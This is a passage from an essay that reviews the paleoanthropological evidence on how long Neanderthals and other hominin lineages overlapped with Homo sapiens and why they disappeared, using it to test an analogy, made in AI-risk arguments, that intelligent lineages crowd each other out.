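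Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* are a much closer match, and their ranges met in the Levant, on the eastern shore of the Mediterranean. *H. sapiens* remains from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel are between 120,000 and 92,000 years old, according to *Hominin Variability and Evolutionary Relationships at Guattari Cave*. The Neanderthal skeletons from the nearby caves of Kebara and Amud are younger, at roughly 60,000 to 50,000 years, and *H. sapiens* was in the region again by about 55,000 years ago.

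Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* may have alternated in the Levant as the climate changed, or they may have overlapped for much of the time. A Neanderthal woman from Tabun cave may be as old as the Skhul people, which would support overlap, but archaeologists dispute her age. Dates from this period often have margins of error of several thousand years, too wide to establish whether the two lineages lived there at the same time or one after the other. In either case, Neanderthals were living in the Levant long after *H. sapiens* first settled there, so the arrival of our species did not lead to their quick and permanent disappearance.

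DNA from interbreeding is firmer evidence of contact. The mitochondrial DNA of Neanderthals and modern humans, which passes only from mother to child, diverged an estimated 495,000 to 387,000 years ago, long after the two populations had separated. The likeliest explanation, according to the *Hypothesis* paper, is that women from our line later joined the Neanderthals' ancestors and passed on their mitochondrial DNA. Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, show a similarly late split.

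In *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans* (2024), the geneticist Joshua Akey's team compared three Neanderthal genomes with those of 2,000 modern humans and estimated that 2.5 to 3.7 percent of Neanderthal DNA came from our lineage. The team found two episodes of interbreeding, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Early humans migrated out of Africa several times, DNA study suggests* dates to 250,000–200,000 and 120,000–100,000 years ago. An earlier review, *Outstanding questions in the study of archaic hominin admixture*, reported somewhat different dates from other methods, with one episode at least 130,000 to 145,000 years ago and another possibly near 300,000.

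The interbreeding that left Neanderthal DNA in living people came much later. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, examined more than 300 ancient and modern genomes and attributed nearly all of this DNA to one extended period, from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* independently dates the interbreeding to about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

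The date of this contact is more certain than its duration. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* (Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter, 2021) showed in simulations that researchers can usually estimate the average date of interbreeding, but can estimate its duration only when the interbreeding was very recent and they know exactly how often DNA recombines at each point in the genome. The later study reduced this problem by using the genomes of people who lived within a few thousand years of the interbreeding, but the 7,000-year figure for the contact period is still approximate.

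These results put the first known contact between the two lineages at least 200,000 years ago and the last around 45,000 years ago. Nobody knows how much of the time in between they spent as neighbours. The Neanderthals survived at least two episodes of contact and lived on for more than 150,000 years after the earlier one. Both episodes are counterexamples to the idea that when two intelligent lineages meet, one soon disappears.

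### The last overlap in Europe

The evidence for a short overlap comes mainly from Europe between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (Higham et al., 2014) dated 40 sites from Russia to Spain. So little of the original radioactive carbon remains at this age that a trace of modern carbon can make a bone seem thousands of years younger. The team used improved methods to remove contamination from about 200 samples, according to the University of Oxford (2014). They found that the Mousterian, the stone-tool tradition associated with Neanderthals, ended between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago. By comparing these dates with those of the earliest European sites then attributed to *H. sapiens*, they estimated an overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years.

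That figure is for the whole continent, and Neanderthals disappeared from different regions at different times. In Time's *Humans and Neanderthals were actually neighbors*, Higham says the two groups lived in Europe together but were "spatially separated", like a mosaic. Some of the coexistence measured across the continent may therefore be between populations living several weeks' walk apart.

Later finds lengthened the estimated overlap in Europe. *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago* (Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) identified 13 hominin bones from a cave at Ranis in central Germany. Mitochondrial DNA recovered from 11 of them all belonged to *H. sapiens*. The oldest layer with the associated stone tools dates to between 47,500 and 45,770 years ago, while directly dated Neanderthals lived in southwestern Europe until about 42,000 years ago.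 The genome study of the Ranis people estimates the European overlap at 5,000 years or more.

Excavators at Grotte Mandrin in southeastern France attribute a milk tooth about 54,000 years old to *H. sapiens*, but it has yielded no DNA to confirm this. If they are right, *H. sapiens* and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for up to 14,000 years. However, the *H. sapiens* group at Mandrin seems to have vanished without displacing the Neanderthals, and only Neanderthal remains and artefacts are known from France between then and about 42,000 years ago.

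The most careful estimate of local coexistence comes from Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens*. They collected 66 radiocarbon dates, mostly from France and northern Spain, with some from Neanderthal bones found in Belgium. They compared two tool traditions, the Châtelperronian, which most specialists attribute to Neanderthals, and the Protoaurignacian, usually attributed to *H. sapiens*. Their method, too, estimates the true beginning or end from the spacing of the known dates.

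The results date the arrival of the Protoaurignacian to between 42,653 and 42,269 years ago and the end of the Neanderthals, based on their bones, to between 40,870 and 40,457 years ago, an overlap of about 1,400 to 2,200 years. Using the end of the Châtelperronian instead of the Neanderthal bones gives an overlap of about 2,400 to 2,900 years. The combined range of 1,400 to 2,900 years understates the uncertainty because it reflects only two ways of running the calculation. The 5 percent limits allow an arrival as early as 44,172 years ago and surviving Neanderthals as late as 38,752 years ago, which would make the overlap about 5,400 years if both extremes were true.

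Estimates of overlap based on tools also depend on who made the tools. Djakovic and colleagues acknowledge that archaeologists dispute whether Neanderthals made Châtelperronian tools. Where Châtelperronian and Protoaurignacian layers occur at the same site, the Protoaurignacian always lies above. This is compatible with the two groups having been neighbours, but it gives no sign that they alternated at the same site.

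Elsewhere, estimates of the overlap vary by region. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* finds that the two lineages' tool traditions overlapped for at least 3,300 years in the upper Danube basin and hardly at all in northern Europe. In Cantabrian Spain, *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* dates the end of the Mousterian to between 47,900 and 45,100 years ago, before the Aurignacian tools of *H. sapiens* appeared there between 43,300 and 40,500 years ago. However, the two lineages did overlap there if Neanderthals made the region's Châtelperronian tools. *The Human Remains From the MIS 6 Site of Grotta Del Poggio* describes a brief overlap in southern Italy, with little or no contact.

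Where the lineages didn't overlap, the newcomers may have entered empty land, and the region isn't a case of two lineages failing to coexist. Even where the dates overlap, contact may have been rare. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* looked for recent *H. sapiens* ancestry in ten Neanderthals who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Interbreeding leaves long stretches of foreign DNA, which break into shorter pieces over the generations. If these Neanderthals had recent *H. sapiens* ancestors, several stretches should have been longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance. The longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans. This rules out recent interbreeding in the ancestry of those ten, but not meetings that produced no children or whose children grew up among *H. sapiens*.

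Two thousand years is about 70 or 80 human generations, which is short compared with how long a species exists but far too long for anyone living then to have noticed a replacement under way. Of the estimates, this one best supports the words "not for long", but it covers only the final phase of a relationship that included at least two earlier rounds of contact. A defender of the AI argument has to explain why that phase is the relevant one. The obvious answer is that *H. sapiens* had changed by then, in numbers or in culture, but that would mean general intelligence alone didn't determine how long the overlap lasted.

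### Did extinction rise with the number of species?

If hominins tended to eliminate each other, species should have died out faster when more of them were alive. van Holstein and Foley tested this with birth–death models, in which every species has some chance at each moment of splitting into two and some chance of dying out. The chance of extinction varies with the number of hominin species alive:

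extinction rate = baseline rate × e^(G × D)

Here D is the number of species, and G, the correlation parameter, is the direction and strength of the relationship. If G is zero, the number of species makes no difference. If G is positive, extinction becomes more frequent as species accumulate.

Crowding-out predicts a positive G. Each additional species with similar needs takes some of the food and land, so the populations of the others shrink, and small populations die out more easily. When biologists find a relationship between extinction and diversity in other animals, it is usually positive.

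Van Holstein and Foley found no clear relationship between extinction and the number of hominin species, either for hominins as a whole or for *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* taken together. In *Homo*, extinction fell as the number of hominin species rose.

| Dates used for *Homo* | Correlation parameter (G) | 95 percent interval | Probability that G is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based model | −4.68 | −7.76 to −0.95 | 99.4% |
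| Within-lifetime model | −7.90 | −10.82 to −4.61 | 100% |
| Published dates, no preservation model | −0.56 | −2.41 to 0.53 | 77.4% |

They know of no other group of organisms with this pattern. New species of *Homo* also seem to have appeared faster when more hominins were alive, though the evidence for that is weaker. They suggest that existing species may have created opportunities for new ones, for instance by changing landscapes with fire, or that crowding drove groups into new territory where they evolved separately. In either case, coexisting with more hominin species would not have made a species go extinct sooner.

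The finding is striking, but it is based on very few events. Only six of the 17 species with estimated dates are extinct members of *Homo*. The list omits *Homo naledi*, *Homo luzonensis* and the Denisovans, whose dates would change the count of species alive at any given time. Van Holstein and Foley ran a separate check on an evolutionary tree, but it covered only the formation of species, so the extinction result has no comparable support from a second method.

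A sudden collapse at the end of the record could produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose five species live together for 300,000 years, and then a long cold period kills four of them, the first at the end of the 300,000 years and the others at 5,000-year intervals. One extinction occurs in the 300,000 years with five species alive, and three occur in the next 15,000 years, with four, three and then two alive. Extinction looks far more frequent when few species exist, although the cold caused all four extinctions and the number of species had no effect.

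The real data resemble this example. In the time-based model, four of the six *Homo* extinctions fall within the last 80,000 years. In the within-lifetime model, all four fall between about 20,000 and 10,000 years ago, much later than the last secure traces of Neanderthals, *H. erectus* and *H. floresiensis*. The fourth species, *H. heidelbergensis*, has no agreed end date. The strongest correlation, −7.90, thus comes from the model with the least believable recent dates. Without those four extinctions, only the early species *H. habilis* and *H. rudolfensis* would remain, too few to estimate any relationship.

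The published dates give a much weaker correlation, probably in part because *H. erectus* is the only hominin listed from 1.0 to 0.7 million years ago, and it did not die out in that time. Those 300,000 years with one species and no extinction pull the correlation towards zero. But the published dates do not account for undiscovered fossils, so other hominins may have been alive then too.

Van Holstein and Foley accept that extinctions with a common cause, such as climate change, could have created the correlation artificially. They doubt that climate is the whole explanation, because their estimated extinction dates fall both before and after major cold episodes. This argument depends on the accuracy of those dates.

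Their other explanation is that an innovative species occasionally replaced several others at about the same time. They suggest that *Homo sapiens* may have replaced the last archaic humans through new ways of thinking and behaving, and that *H. erectus* may have replaced early *Homo* through changes in diet, growth and reproduction. A related possibility is that climate caused most of the late extinctions, while *H. sapiens* occupied so many habitats that no new species could form. The University of Cambridge, announcing the study, called our species "the ultimate generalisers" and said competition with it may have contributed to the extinction of all other *Homo* species.

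If that is right, *Homo sapiens* was an exception in a genus whose members had often coexisted for hundreds of thousands of years, although *H. erectus* may have been an earlier exception. This would weaken the claim that intelligent lineages generally crowd each other out, but an unusually capable newcomer might still do so. The models did not test whether diversity varied with climate, so we can't tell from them whether *H. sapiens* replaced the other lineages or a change in climate ended several at once.

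## Did Homo sapiens cause the others to disappear?

The base-rate claim requires that the other lineages disappeared because of *Homo sapiens* and would have lasted longer without it. A short overlap doesn't establish this, and fossils can't show what would have happened otherwise, so researchers model ancient populations with and without *Homo sapiens* and compare the results. For the AI argument, it also matters how one lineage displaced another. The cause may have been greater intelligence, larger numbers, a more favourable homeland or a disease.

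Almost all research on this question concerns the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed explanations into demography, environment, competition and interbreeding, and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. Interbreeding could have diluted a small population's genes until no separate lineage remained. The other three would explain why so few Neanderthals were left.

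### Longrich's case for human responsibility

In The Conversation, Nick Longrich argues that *Homo sapiens* caused all eight disappearances on his list, because their timing follows the spread of our species and no eruption, asteroid or change of climate obviously explains them. In Europe, which has the best record, the Neanderthals vanished within a few thousand years of our arrival. He says interbreeding proves that the other lineages disappeared only after meeting us. He proposes population growth as the mechanism. Unchecked human populations have historically doubled every 25 years, so bands of hunters would soon have run short of food and fought their neighbours for land.

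The evidence for fighting between lineages is poor, and Hoel's "almost certainly" goes well beyond it. Longrich cites a massacre of at least 27 people at Nataruk in Kenya 10,000 years ago and a spear point in the pelvis of the 9,000-year-old Kennewick Man from North America. The victims were all *Homo sapiens*, and they died some 30,000 years after the last Neanderthals. Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025) write in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* that nobody has substantiated direct confrontations between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. The best-known candidate is a partly healed wound in the rib of a Neanderthal from Shanidar. A light thrown weapon could have caused it, but so could an accident or another Neanderthal.

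Longrich also reasons that the Neanderthals must have won many battles, because they held out for thousands of years. This assumes there were battles, but competition for food without any violence would also have taken thousands of years to drive them extinct.

His argument from timing works much better for the Neanderthals than for the others. Most of the others have no reliable end date, or their last known fossils are older than the first evidence of *Homo sapiens* in their region. Interbreeding shows that the Neanderthals met *Homo sapiens*, but it doesn't show that *Homo sapiens* caused their extinction, since they survived for more than 150,000 years after the first known contact.

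In *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*, the historian Peter Sahlins writes that since 2007 researchers have proposed the Campanian Ignimbrite eruption near Naples as a cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. He dates the eruption to 39,280 years ago, give or take 110 years, and puts its volume at 500 cubic kilometres of magma. The Oxford team dates the end of Neanderthal tools to between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, so the eruption came at the very end of the process, when Neanderthals had probably already gone from most of Europe.

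Sahlins, who argues that people project their own fears onto the Neanderthals, also notes that the idea of a fatal disease gained support during and after the COVID-19 epidemic. He says that a 2024 study of a 50,000-year-old herpes infection confirmed that *Homo sapiens* passed germs to Neanderthals who had no immunity. But a virus in ancient remains shows only that somebody was infected, not that the infection came from *Homo sapiens* or that it reduced the population. If disease did play a part, *Homo sapiens* would have been the cause, but its intelligence would have been irrelevant.

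### Competition for the same food

Ecologists call the underlying idea competitive exclusion, or Gause's principle: two species that live in the same way on the same limited resources cannot coexist indefinitely. Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, applies it in a very simple form. Let N be the number of Neanderthals and C the number of modern humans. Then

growth of N = N × (F − β)

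growth of C = C × (F − sβ)

where F is a birth rate that both populations share and that falls as their combined number rises, β is the Neanderthal death rate, and s is a number just below 1 that gives modern humans a slightly lower death rate. The ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans then shrinks in proportion to e^(−β(1−s)t), where t is time.

Flores takes 1/(β(1−s)) as the time to extinction. With a lifespan of 30 to 40 years and an extinction lasting 5,000 to 10,000 years, s is between 0.992 and 0.997, so the death rates differ by less than 1 percent. This understates the required difference, because the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans falls only by a factor of about 2.7 in that time. Going from equal numbers to one Neanderthal per 10,000 modern humans takes about nine times as long. For that to happen within 5,000 to 10,000 years, the death rates would have to differ by roughly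 3 to 7 percent, which is still far too small a difference to detect in an excavation.

In Flores's model, a small competitive advantage is enough for one population to eliminate the other, but the model can't establish that the two competed. Flores assumes that both populations depend on exactly the same resources, so any lasting difference in death rates eventually eliminates one of them. If their diets had differed enough, each population would have limited its own growth more than the other's, and both could have survived.

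In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki added culture to this kind of model. A richer culture allows the same land to support more people, and a larger population can maintain a richer culture. Because of this feedback, a small group of newcomers with a large enough cultural lead can grow and displace a larger resident population. This explains how a few immigrants could have replaced the established inhabitants of a continent. The newcomers' advantage could be entirely cultural, so the same thing could happen between two groups with identical brains.

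Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, matched dated archaeological sites to simulations of past climate and found that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* used similar environments. In southwestern Europe, the Neanderthals' range contracted as *Homo sapiens* expanded, although the climates Neanderthals had previously lived in were still available. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition, rather than climate, caused the contraction.

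But competition requires both groups to be present, and in some places they may not have been. Rhodes, Starkovich and Conard (2019), in *Did climate determine Late Pleistocene settlement dynamics in the Ach Valley*, report that Neanderthals and modern humans used the German cave of Hohle Fels with little or no overlap. In Portugal, according to *The early Aurignacian dispersal of modern humans into westernmost Eurasia*, whether the two groups overlapped depends on the dating of one layer in one cave. They may have lived near each other if the dates are right, but if the dates are too young, the last Neanderthals may have gone before modern humans came. Across much of western Eurasia, excavators find empty layers between the last Neanderthal occupation and the first modern human one. Severe cold and drought may have driven Neanderthals out of these regions before modern humans arrived.

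### Replacement without an advantage

Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2017 that the Neanderthals could have died out by chance. Neither population in their simulation had an inherent advantage, but modern humans kept arriving from Africa in what Kolodny called "a tiny, tiny trickle of small bands". According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Fate of Neanderthals may have been sealed when early humans started migrating*, they ran the simulation more than a million times under various assumptions, and the Neanderthals generally went extinct.

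Homo sapiens could have replaced the Neanderthals even without a competitive advantage, because only Homo sapiens could be replenished. When two populations are equally matched, the chance that one eventually takes over the whole territory equals its share of the bands at the start. Newcomers who make up 5 percent of the bands therefore have a 5 percent chance of replacing everyone else. If they die out instead, more can come from Africa and try again, but the Neanderthals cannot return once they are gone. After 45 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90 percent.

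Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, tested chance against advantage. ("Drift" is random change in the size of populations, and "fitness" here means success in spreading.) They lined up 50 Neanderthal bands beside 50 modern human bands. In each cycle, every band has a 1 percent chance of dying, and a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place. At the border, where a dying band has one neighbour of each type, the modern human band wins with probability *f*. If *f* is 0.5, the outcome is pure chance. Otherwise the probability that modern humans take over all 100 places is

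1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − f) ÷ f)^50)

which gives about 88 percent for an *f* of 0.51 and 98 percent for 0.52. A tiny advantage in each local contest almost settles the result for the continent.

The two explanations also differ in how fast replacement happens. Replacement takes about 250,000 cycles by pure chance but only 50,000 when *f* is 0.55. Shultz and colleagues converted cycles into years by assuming that the real replacement took 10,000 years. The average band would then have lasted 20 years at an *f* of 0.55 but only four under pure chance, too short for its children to grow up. If bands lasted 20 years, replacement by chance would have taken at least 50,000 years, far longer than the final overlap in Europe.

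Their remaining objection is that modern humans replaced three populations: archaic Africans, Neanderthals and Denisovans. If modern humans had an even chance of prevailing each time, the probability of prevailing all three times would be 12.5 percent. That is too high to rule out chance, and the calculation treats the encounters as independent, although the same growing population took part in all of them.

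Shultz and colleagues object that one-sided migration assumes an advantage without stating it, since something must explain why one group could enter the other's territory but not the reverse. They say the same about a larger starting population. This is reasonable up to a point, but the advantage could have come from the homeland rather than the people. Africa was larger than ice-age Europe and mostly warmer, so it could have supported more people even if each of them was no better at surviving than a Neanderthal.

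The base-rate claim is compatible with either side of this dispute, because in both models the Neanderthals disappear after a rival arrives. The second species argument depends on a difference in intelligence, so it is not compatible with both.

### Small numbers and bad luck

Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) left *Homo sapiens* out of their model and simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone eliminated only the smallest. They then added random variation in births and deaths, and the Allee effect, in which a population below a certain size shrinks further because people struggle to find mates or to hunt and protect children together. With all three factors combined, populations of every size they tried could die out. "Humans were not needed for the Neanderthals to go extinct," Vaesen told The Guardian, according to The Scientist's *Homo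 sapiens Might Not Be Responsible for Neanderthal Demise*.

The Neanderthal population was certainly small. Superinteressante's *Neandertais podem ter sido extintos por “má sorte”, diz estudo* puts it at 10,000 to 70,000 when they met *Homo sapiens*. UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate* reports that Joshua Akey's team lowered its estimate of their effective population from 3,400 to 2,400. Effective population is roughly the number of breeding individuals needed to account for the observed genetic diversity, and is usually well below the total population.

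Superinteressante also describes a separate 2019 study in which a 2.7 percent fall in fertility was enough to drive the Neanderthals to extinction in 10,000 years. Such a small fall can do this because its effect compounds. If a population of 70,000 had been just replacing itself and each generation then became 2.7 percent smaller than the last, about one person would remain after 400 generations of 25 years.

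But Neanderthals lived in Europe for more than 200,000 years. If they had faced a one-in-five chance of dying out in every 10,000 years, they would have had only about a 1 percent chance of lasting that long. Their small numbers help explain their extinction, but something else must explain its timing. Currie and Meneganzin (2022) argue more generally that demography can't be separated from environment and competition. A cold climate or a rival could be what keeps a population small.

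In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) used mitochondrial DNA to estimate the Neanderthals' effective population size. They found that it fell sharply from about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. The Neanderthals had recovered from an earlier contraction. According to the University of Bordeaux, most late Neanderthals descended from one population in southwestern France that spread across the continent after about 65,000 years ago. By the time of the final decline, *Homo sapiens* had reached central Europe, but food was also becoming scarcer, so the genetic evidence doesn't separate the two possible causes.

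The role of luck came up again in the press in autumn 2026. In a New York Times article, translated in La Nación as *¿Qué les pasó a los neandertales?*, Chris Stringer calls the present "a strange time" and asks why we are the last ones left. The archaeologist Eleanor Scerri recalls that in the 1980s it was fashionable to say that we survived because we were the best. According to the article, later evidence has narrowed the mental gap between *Homo sapiens* and its relatives, and small groups of both sometimes vanished without descendants in a thinly populated landscape. The article also raises the question of how much of our advantage was luck. Antena 3's *Ce s-a întâmplat cu neanderthalienii?* summarises the answer as possibly less superiority and more luck.

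Luck could mean two things here. Perhaps chance decided only which of the two lineages survived, in which case the record could still support a rule that one of them disappears. Or perhaps the Neanderthals could easily have lasted beside *Homo sapiens*, in which case their disappearance would be weak evidence for such a rule. Vaesen's model fits neither description exactly, because its Neanderthals die out without any rival.

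### Climate and the loss of habitat

*Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) makes the broadest case for climate. It combines 2,754 archaeological records, each an age estimate, from 759 fossil localities with a climate emulator, which is a statistical approximation of a climate model, used because the full model is too slow to run over millions of years. The emulator gave temperature, rainfall and plant growth every 1,000 years, so the team could estimate the climate at each site when hominins lived there.

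They divided each species' existence into slices of time and compared the climates it occupied during each slice with those it occupied over its whole existence. Their measure, Schoener's D, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. In its basic form,

D = 1 − ½ × Σ|p − q|

where p and q are the proportions of the two sets that fall in each kind of climate. Suppose a species lived equally in four kinds of climate over its existence but in only one of them at the end. The proportions differ by 0.75 for that climate and by 0.25 for each of the other three. The total is 1.5, and D is 0.25.

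Raia and colleagues expected D to stay about the same, because fire, clothing and migration should have let these species cope with changing conditions. For most of their existence it did, but in the last slice before extinction it fell suddenly for *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals. It did not fall for *Homo sapiens*, or for two early species that the team thinks evolved into later ones instead of dying out. When the team shuffled the climates among the sites at random, the fall disappeared.

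A rival that pushed a species into a small corner of its range could also have reduced the variety of climates the species occupied. To check for this, the team measured the area enclosing each species' sites. The final range of *H. heidelbergensis* was larger than ever, and that of the Neanderthals was not unusually small. Only *H. erectus* had a significantly reduced range, which had begun to shrink before the last time slice.

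The team also used the climates each species occupied in its second-last slice to estimate how vulnerable it would have been to the conditions of the last one. All three extinct species were more vulnerable than *Homo sapiens*, although the Neanderthals were the least vulnerable of the three. The Neanderthal result held even when the calculation started from a time before *Homo sapiens* reached Europe. Raia and colleagues conclude that climate change was the main factor in the extinction of *Homo* species, and that competition with *Homo sapiens* probably added to the Neanderthals' risk.

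A niche model like this cannot show why a species died out. It describes the climates at places where hominins left remains, and a species may appear in only a narrow range of climates because it could not tolerate others, because a rival already occupied them, or because archaeologists have not found its other sites. The test of range size makes the explanation involving a rival less likely but doesn't exclude it, since a rival could have driven Neanderthals out of the best valleys throughout Europe without changing the outline of their range. A highly vulnerable species may also survive.

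The evidence is also much thinner for the older species. After removing duplicates, Raia and colleagues had 1,361 occurrences of Neanderthals in their stricter data set but only 61 of *H. erectus*. The last time slices for *H. erectus* and *H. heidelbergensis* are on the order of 100,000 years long, which is too long to match either extinction to a particular drought or cold spell. They also count Chinese fossils from Dali and Jinniushan as late *H. heidelbergensis*, though many specialists now group these with the Harbin skull. If those people were Denisovans, their lineage survived long after its supposed extinction.

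Other habitat studies disagree about the Neanderthals. Degioanni and colleagues used temperature, rainfall and other conditions at 123 Neanderthal sites to estimate how suitable the rest of Europe and its surroundings were for them. The proportion of land that scored above 0.8 out of 1 was 2.2 percent between 90,000 and 83,000 years ago, 3.3 percent in the next period and 3.1 percent at the end, about 50,000 years ago. They conclude that the environment probably did not predispose Neanderthals to disappear, but their study stops 10,000 years before the disappearance.

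*The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* covers the later period and does find a gradual loss of habitat. But around the time the Neanderthals disappeared, the climatically suitable area was about as large as it had been at three earlier low points, 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, all of which they survived. This is one of the better arguments that *Homo sapiens* played a role, since something besides the size of the habitat was probably different the last time, and the arrival of *Homo sapiens* is the obvious candidate. However, according to the same study, the habitat had also not recovered fully between the most recent cold phases.

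### Simulations that compare the causes

A few simulations include both climate and *Homo sapiens*, so researchers can remove one and see the effect of the other. In 2020 the climate scientist Axel Timmermann published a model in which Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* spread across Eurasia while food supplies changed with the climate. Abrupt cold spells alone did not reproduce the Neanderthals' disappearance, and interbreeding had only a small effect. The model produced a realistic result only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting the food both groups needed.

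Marco Vidal-Cordasco and two colleagues reached a different conclusion about that advantage in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* (Science Advances, November 2026). They estimated how much food each part of Europe could provide from 55,000 years ago onwards and ran thousands of simulations of bands that grew, moved and died out. In these simulations, the arrival of *Homo sapiens* made Neanderthal extinction more likely even when the newcomers had no selective advantage.

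Discover's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction* reports that without *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals often vanished from particular regions but died out completely in fewer than 2 percent of simulation runs. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) gives the matching survival figure, 98 percent, but for runs with small numbers of *Homo sapiens*. When cold emptied a region, Neanderthals from elsewhere could normally resettle it once conditions improved, but expanding modern human populations hindered this. The remaining Neanderthal bands became isolated, and isolated bands were the most likely to die out.

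These results probably differ from Vaesen's partly because bands in the newer model can resettle empty land, while Vaesen and colleagues followed separate populations of fixed starting size. The 98 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions about births, deaths and movement, so it should not be read as the probability that the real Neanderthals would have survived.

The claim that *Homo sapiens* needed no advantage is also open to dispute. Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026) reports that modern humans could reach population densities about 25 percent higher than the Neanderthals'. Shultz and colleagues would presumably count that as an advantage. It need not be an advantage in intelligence, but the higher density still needs an explanation.

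Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, mapped suitable habitat for Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* between 60,000 and 35,000 years ago. They looked for core regions that were large and productive enough to support a stable population and linked to other such regions. St-Cyr-Leroux (2026), in *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?*, reports that *Homo sapiens* had the better-connected network, and that neither climate nor competition alone explains the Neanderthals' disappearance. Burke's team assumed that a band of 25 to 50 people had a territory of about 2,500 square kilometres, based on records of more recent hunter-gatherers. If Neanderthals used land differently, their real networks may have been better or worse connected than the map suggests.

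Neanderthals and modern humans may barely have met on the Iberian Peninsula. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* simulated the Neanderthal population there between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago. In the simulations, cold episodes alone wiped out the population only if it was already fragile. Schreiber (2025), in *Climate driven model explores Neanderthal and modern human overlap in Iberia*, describes the same team's simulations of both groups. In most of them, the two did not overlap enough to interact.

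Together, the studies support the view that *Homo sapiens* was one cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance from Europe as a whole, even if cold or chance emptied some regions first. The main evidence is that Neanderthals had survived comparable climates before, and that in models where they can resettle lost ground, they seldom die out without a rival. The evidence for killing is very weak. The evidence that *Homo sapiens* prevailed through greater intelligence is no better, because migration, population density and connections between groups can each produce the same result without it. Shara Bailey, a biological anthropologist quoted in Live Science's *Did we kill the Neanderthals?*, considers the question answered, but says the answer "is complex".

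### The other lineages

Researchers know much less about why the other lineages disappeared. Raia and colleagues had to leave out the Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo luzonensis* and *Homo naledi* because their fossils come from too few places and periods.

The Denisovans are the next best candidate for a lineage that *Homo sapiens* caused to disappear. The two certainly met, and the latest Denisovan fossils may date from a time when modern humans were already widespread in Asia. But nobody knows when the last Denisovans died or whether modern humans lived nearby at the time. The argument that modern humans caused their disappearance depends mainly on the Denisovans' resemblance to the Neanderthals.

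The dates for *Homo erectus* on Java are evidence against *Homo sapiens* having caused its extinction. Raia and colleagues put its youngest secure fossils at about 112,000 years ago and the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in the region at about 60,000. *H. erectus* may have survived long enough to meet *Homo sapiens* without leaving any known fossils, but there is no evidence of such an encounter. There is somewhat more evidence that climate was the cause. The last *H. erectus* occupied the warmest and wettest areas available to it, during a glacial period colder than any it had experienced before.

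A local cause is better documented for *Homo floresiensis*. In 2025 a team led by Michael Gagan used the chemistry of a stalagmite to reconstruct past rainfall on Flores. The island became drier from about 76,000 years ago and had a severe drought about 61,000 years ago, close to the age of the last *H. floresiensis* bones. The dwarf elephants that *H. floresiensis* hunted also declined. Climate is therefore a plausible cause, but the matching dates do not prove that drought caused the extinction, just as matching dates would not prove that humans did. *Homo sapiens* may have reached the region by then, and *H. floresiensis* could have met them while searching for water, but no site has evidence of such a meeting.

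There is no usable evidence of why, or even when, *H. luzonensis* and *H. naledi* disappeared. Modern humans or their immediate ancestors lived in Africa at the same time as *H. naledi*, but this alone doesn't show that they lived in the same area.

Raia and colleagues treat the end of *H. heidelbergensis* as a true extinction, not a gradual change into other species, because some of its fossils are younger than the first Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. They argue that *Homo sapiens* could not have been responsible, since the youngest *H. heidelbergensis* sites, from Spain to China, are at least 50,000 years older than the first *Homo sapiens* outside Africa. This argument does not cover Africa, where a late branch of *H. heidelbergensis* could have lived alongside our species.

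### Shared and local causes

Two of the proposed causes, repeated climate swings and the growth and spread of *Homo sapiens*, could have affected several lineages. The swings between cold and warm periods changed food supplies across the Old World. *Homo sapiens* reached both the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, and may have reached the small-bodied hominins of the Southeast Asian islands. If one expanding population ended two lineages, those disappearances are partly the same event and are weaker as separate evidence for a base rate.

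Raia and colleagues propose a single climate-driven path to extinction, because the niches of three species narrowed at a similar pace shortly before they died out. The path may have been similar, but the extinctions were too far apart in time for a single cold spell or drought to explain all three. The last known *H. erectus* fossils, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old, Flores was driest about 61,000 years ago, and food in Europe declined most sharply between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago.

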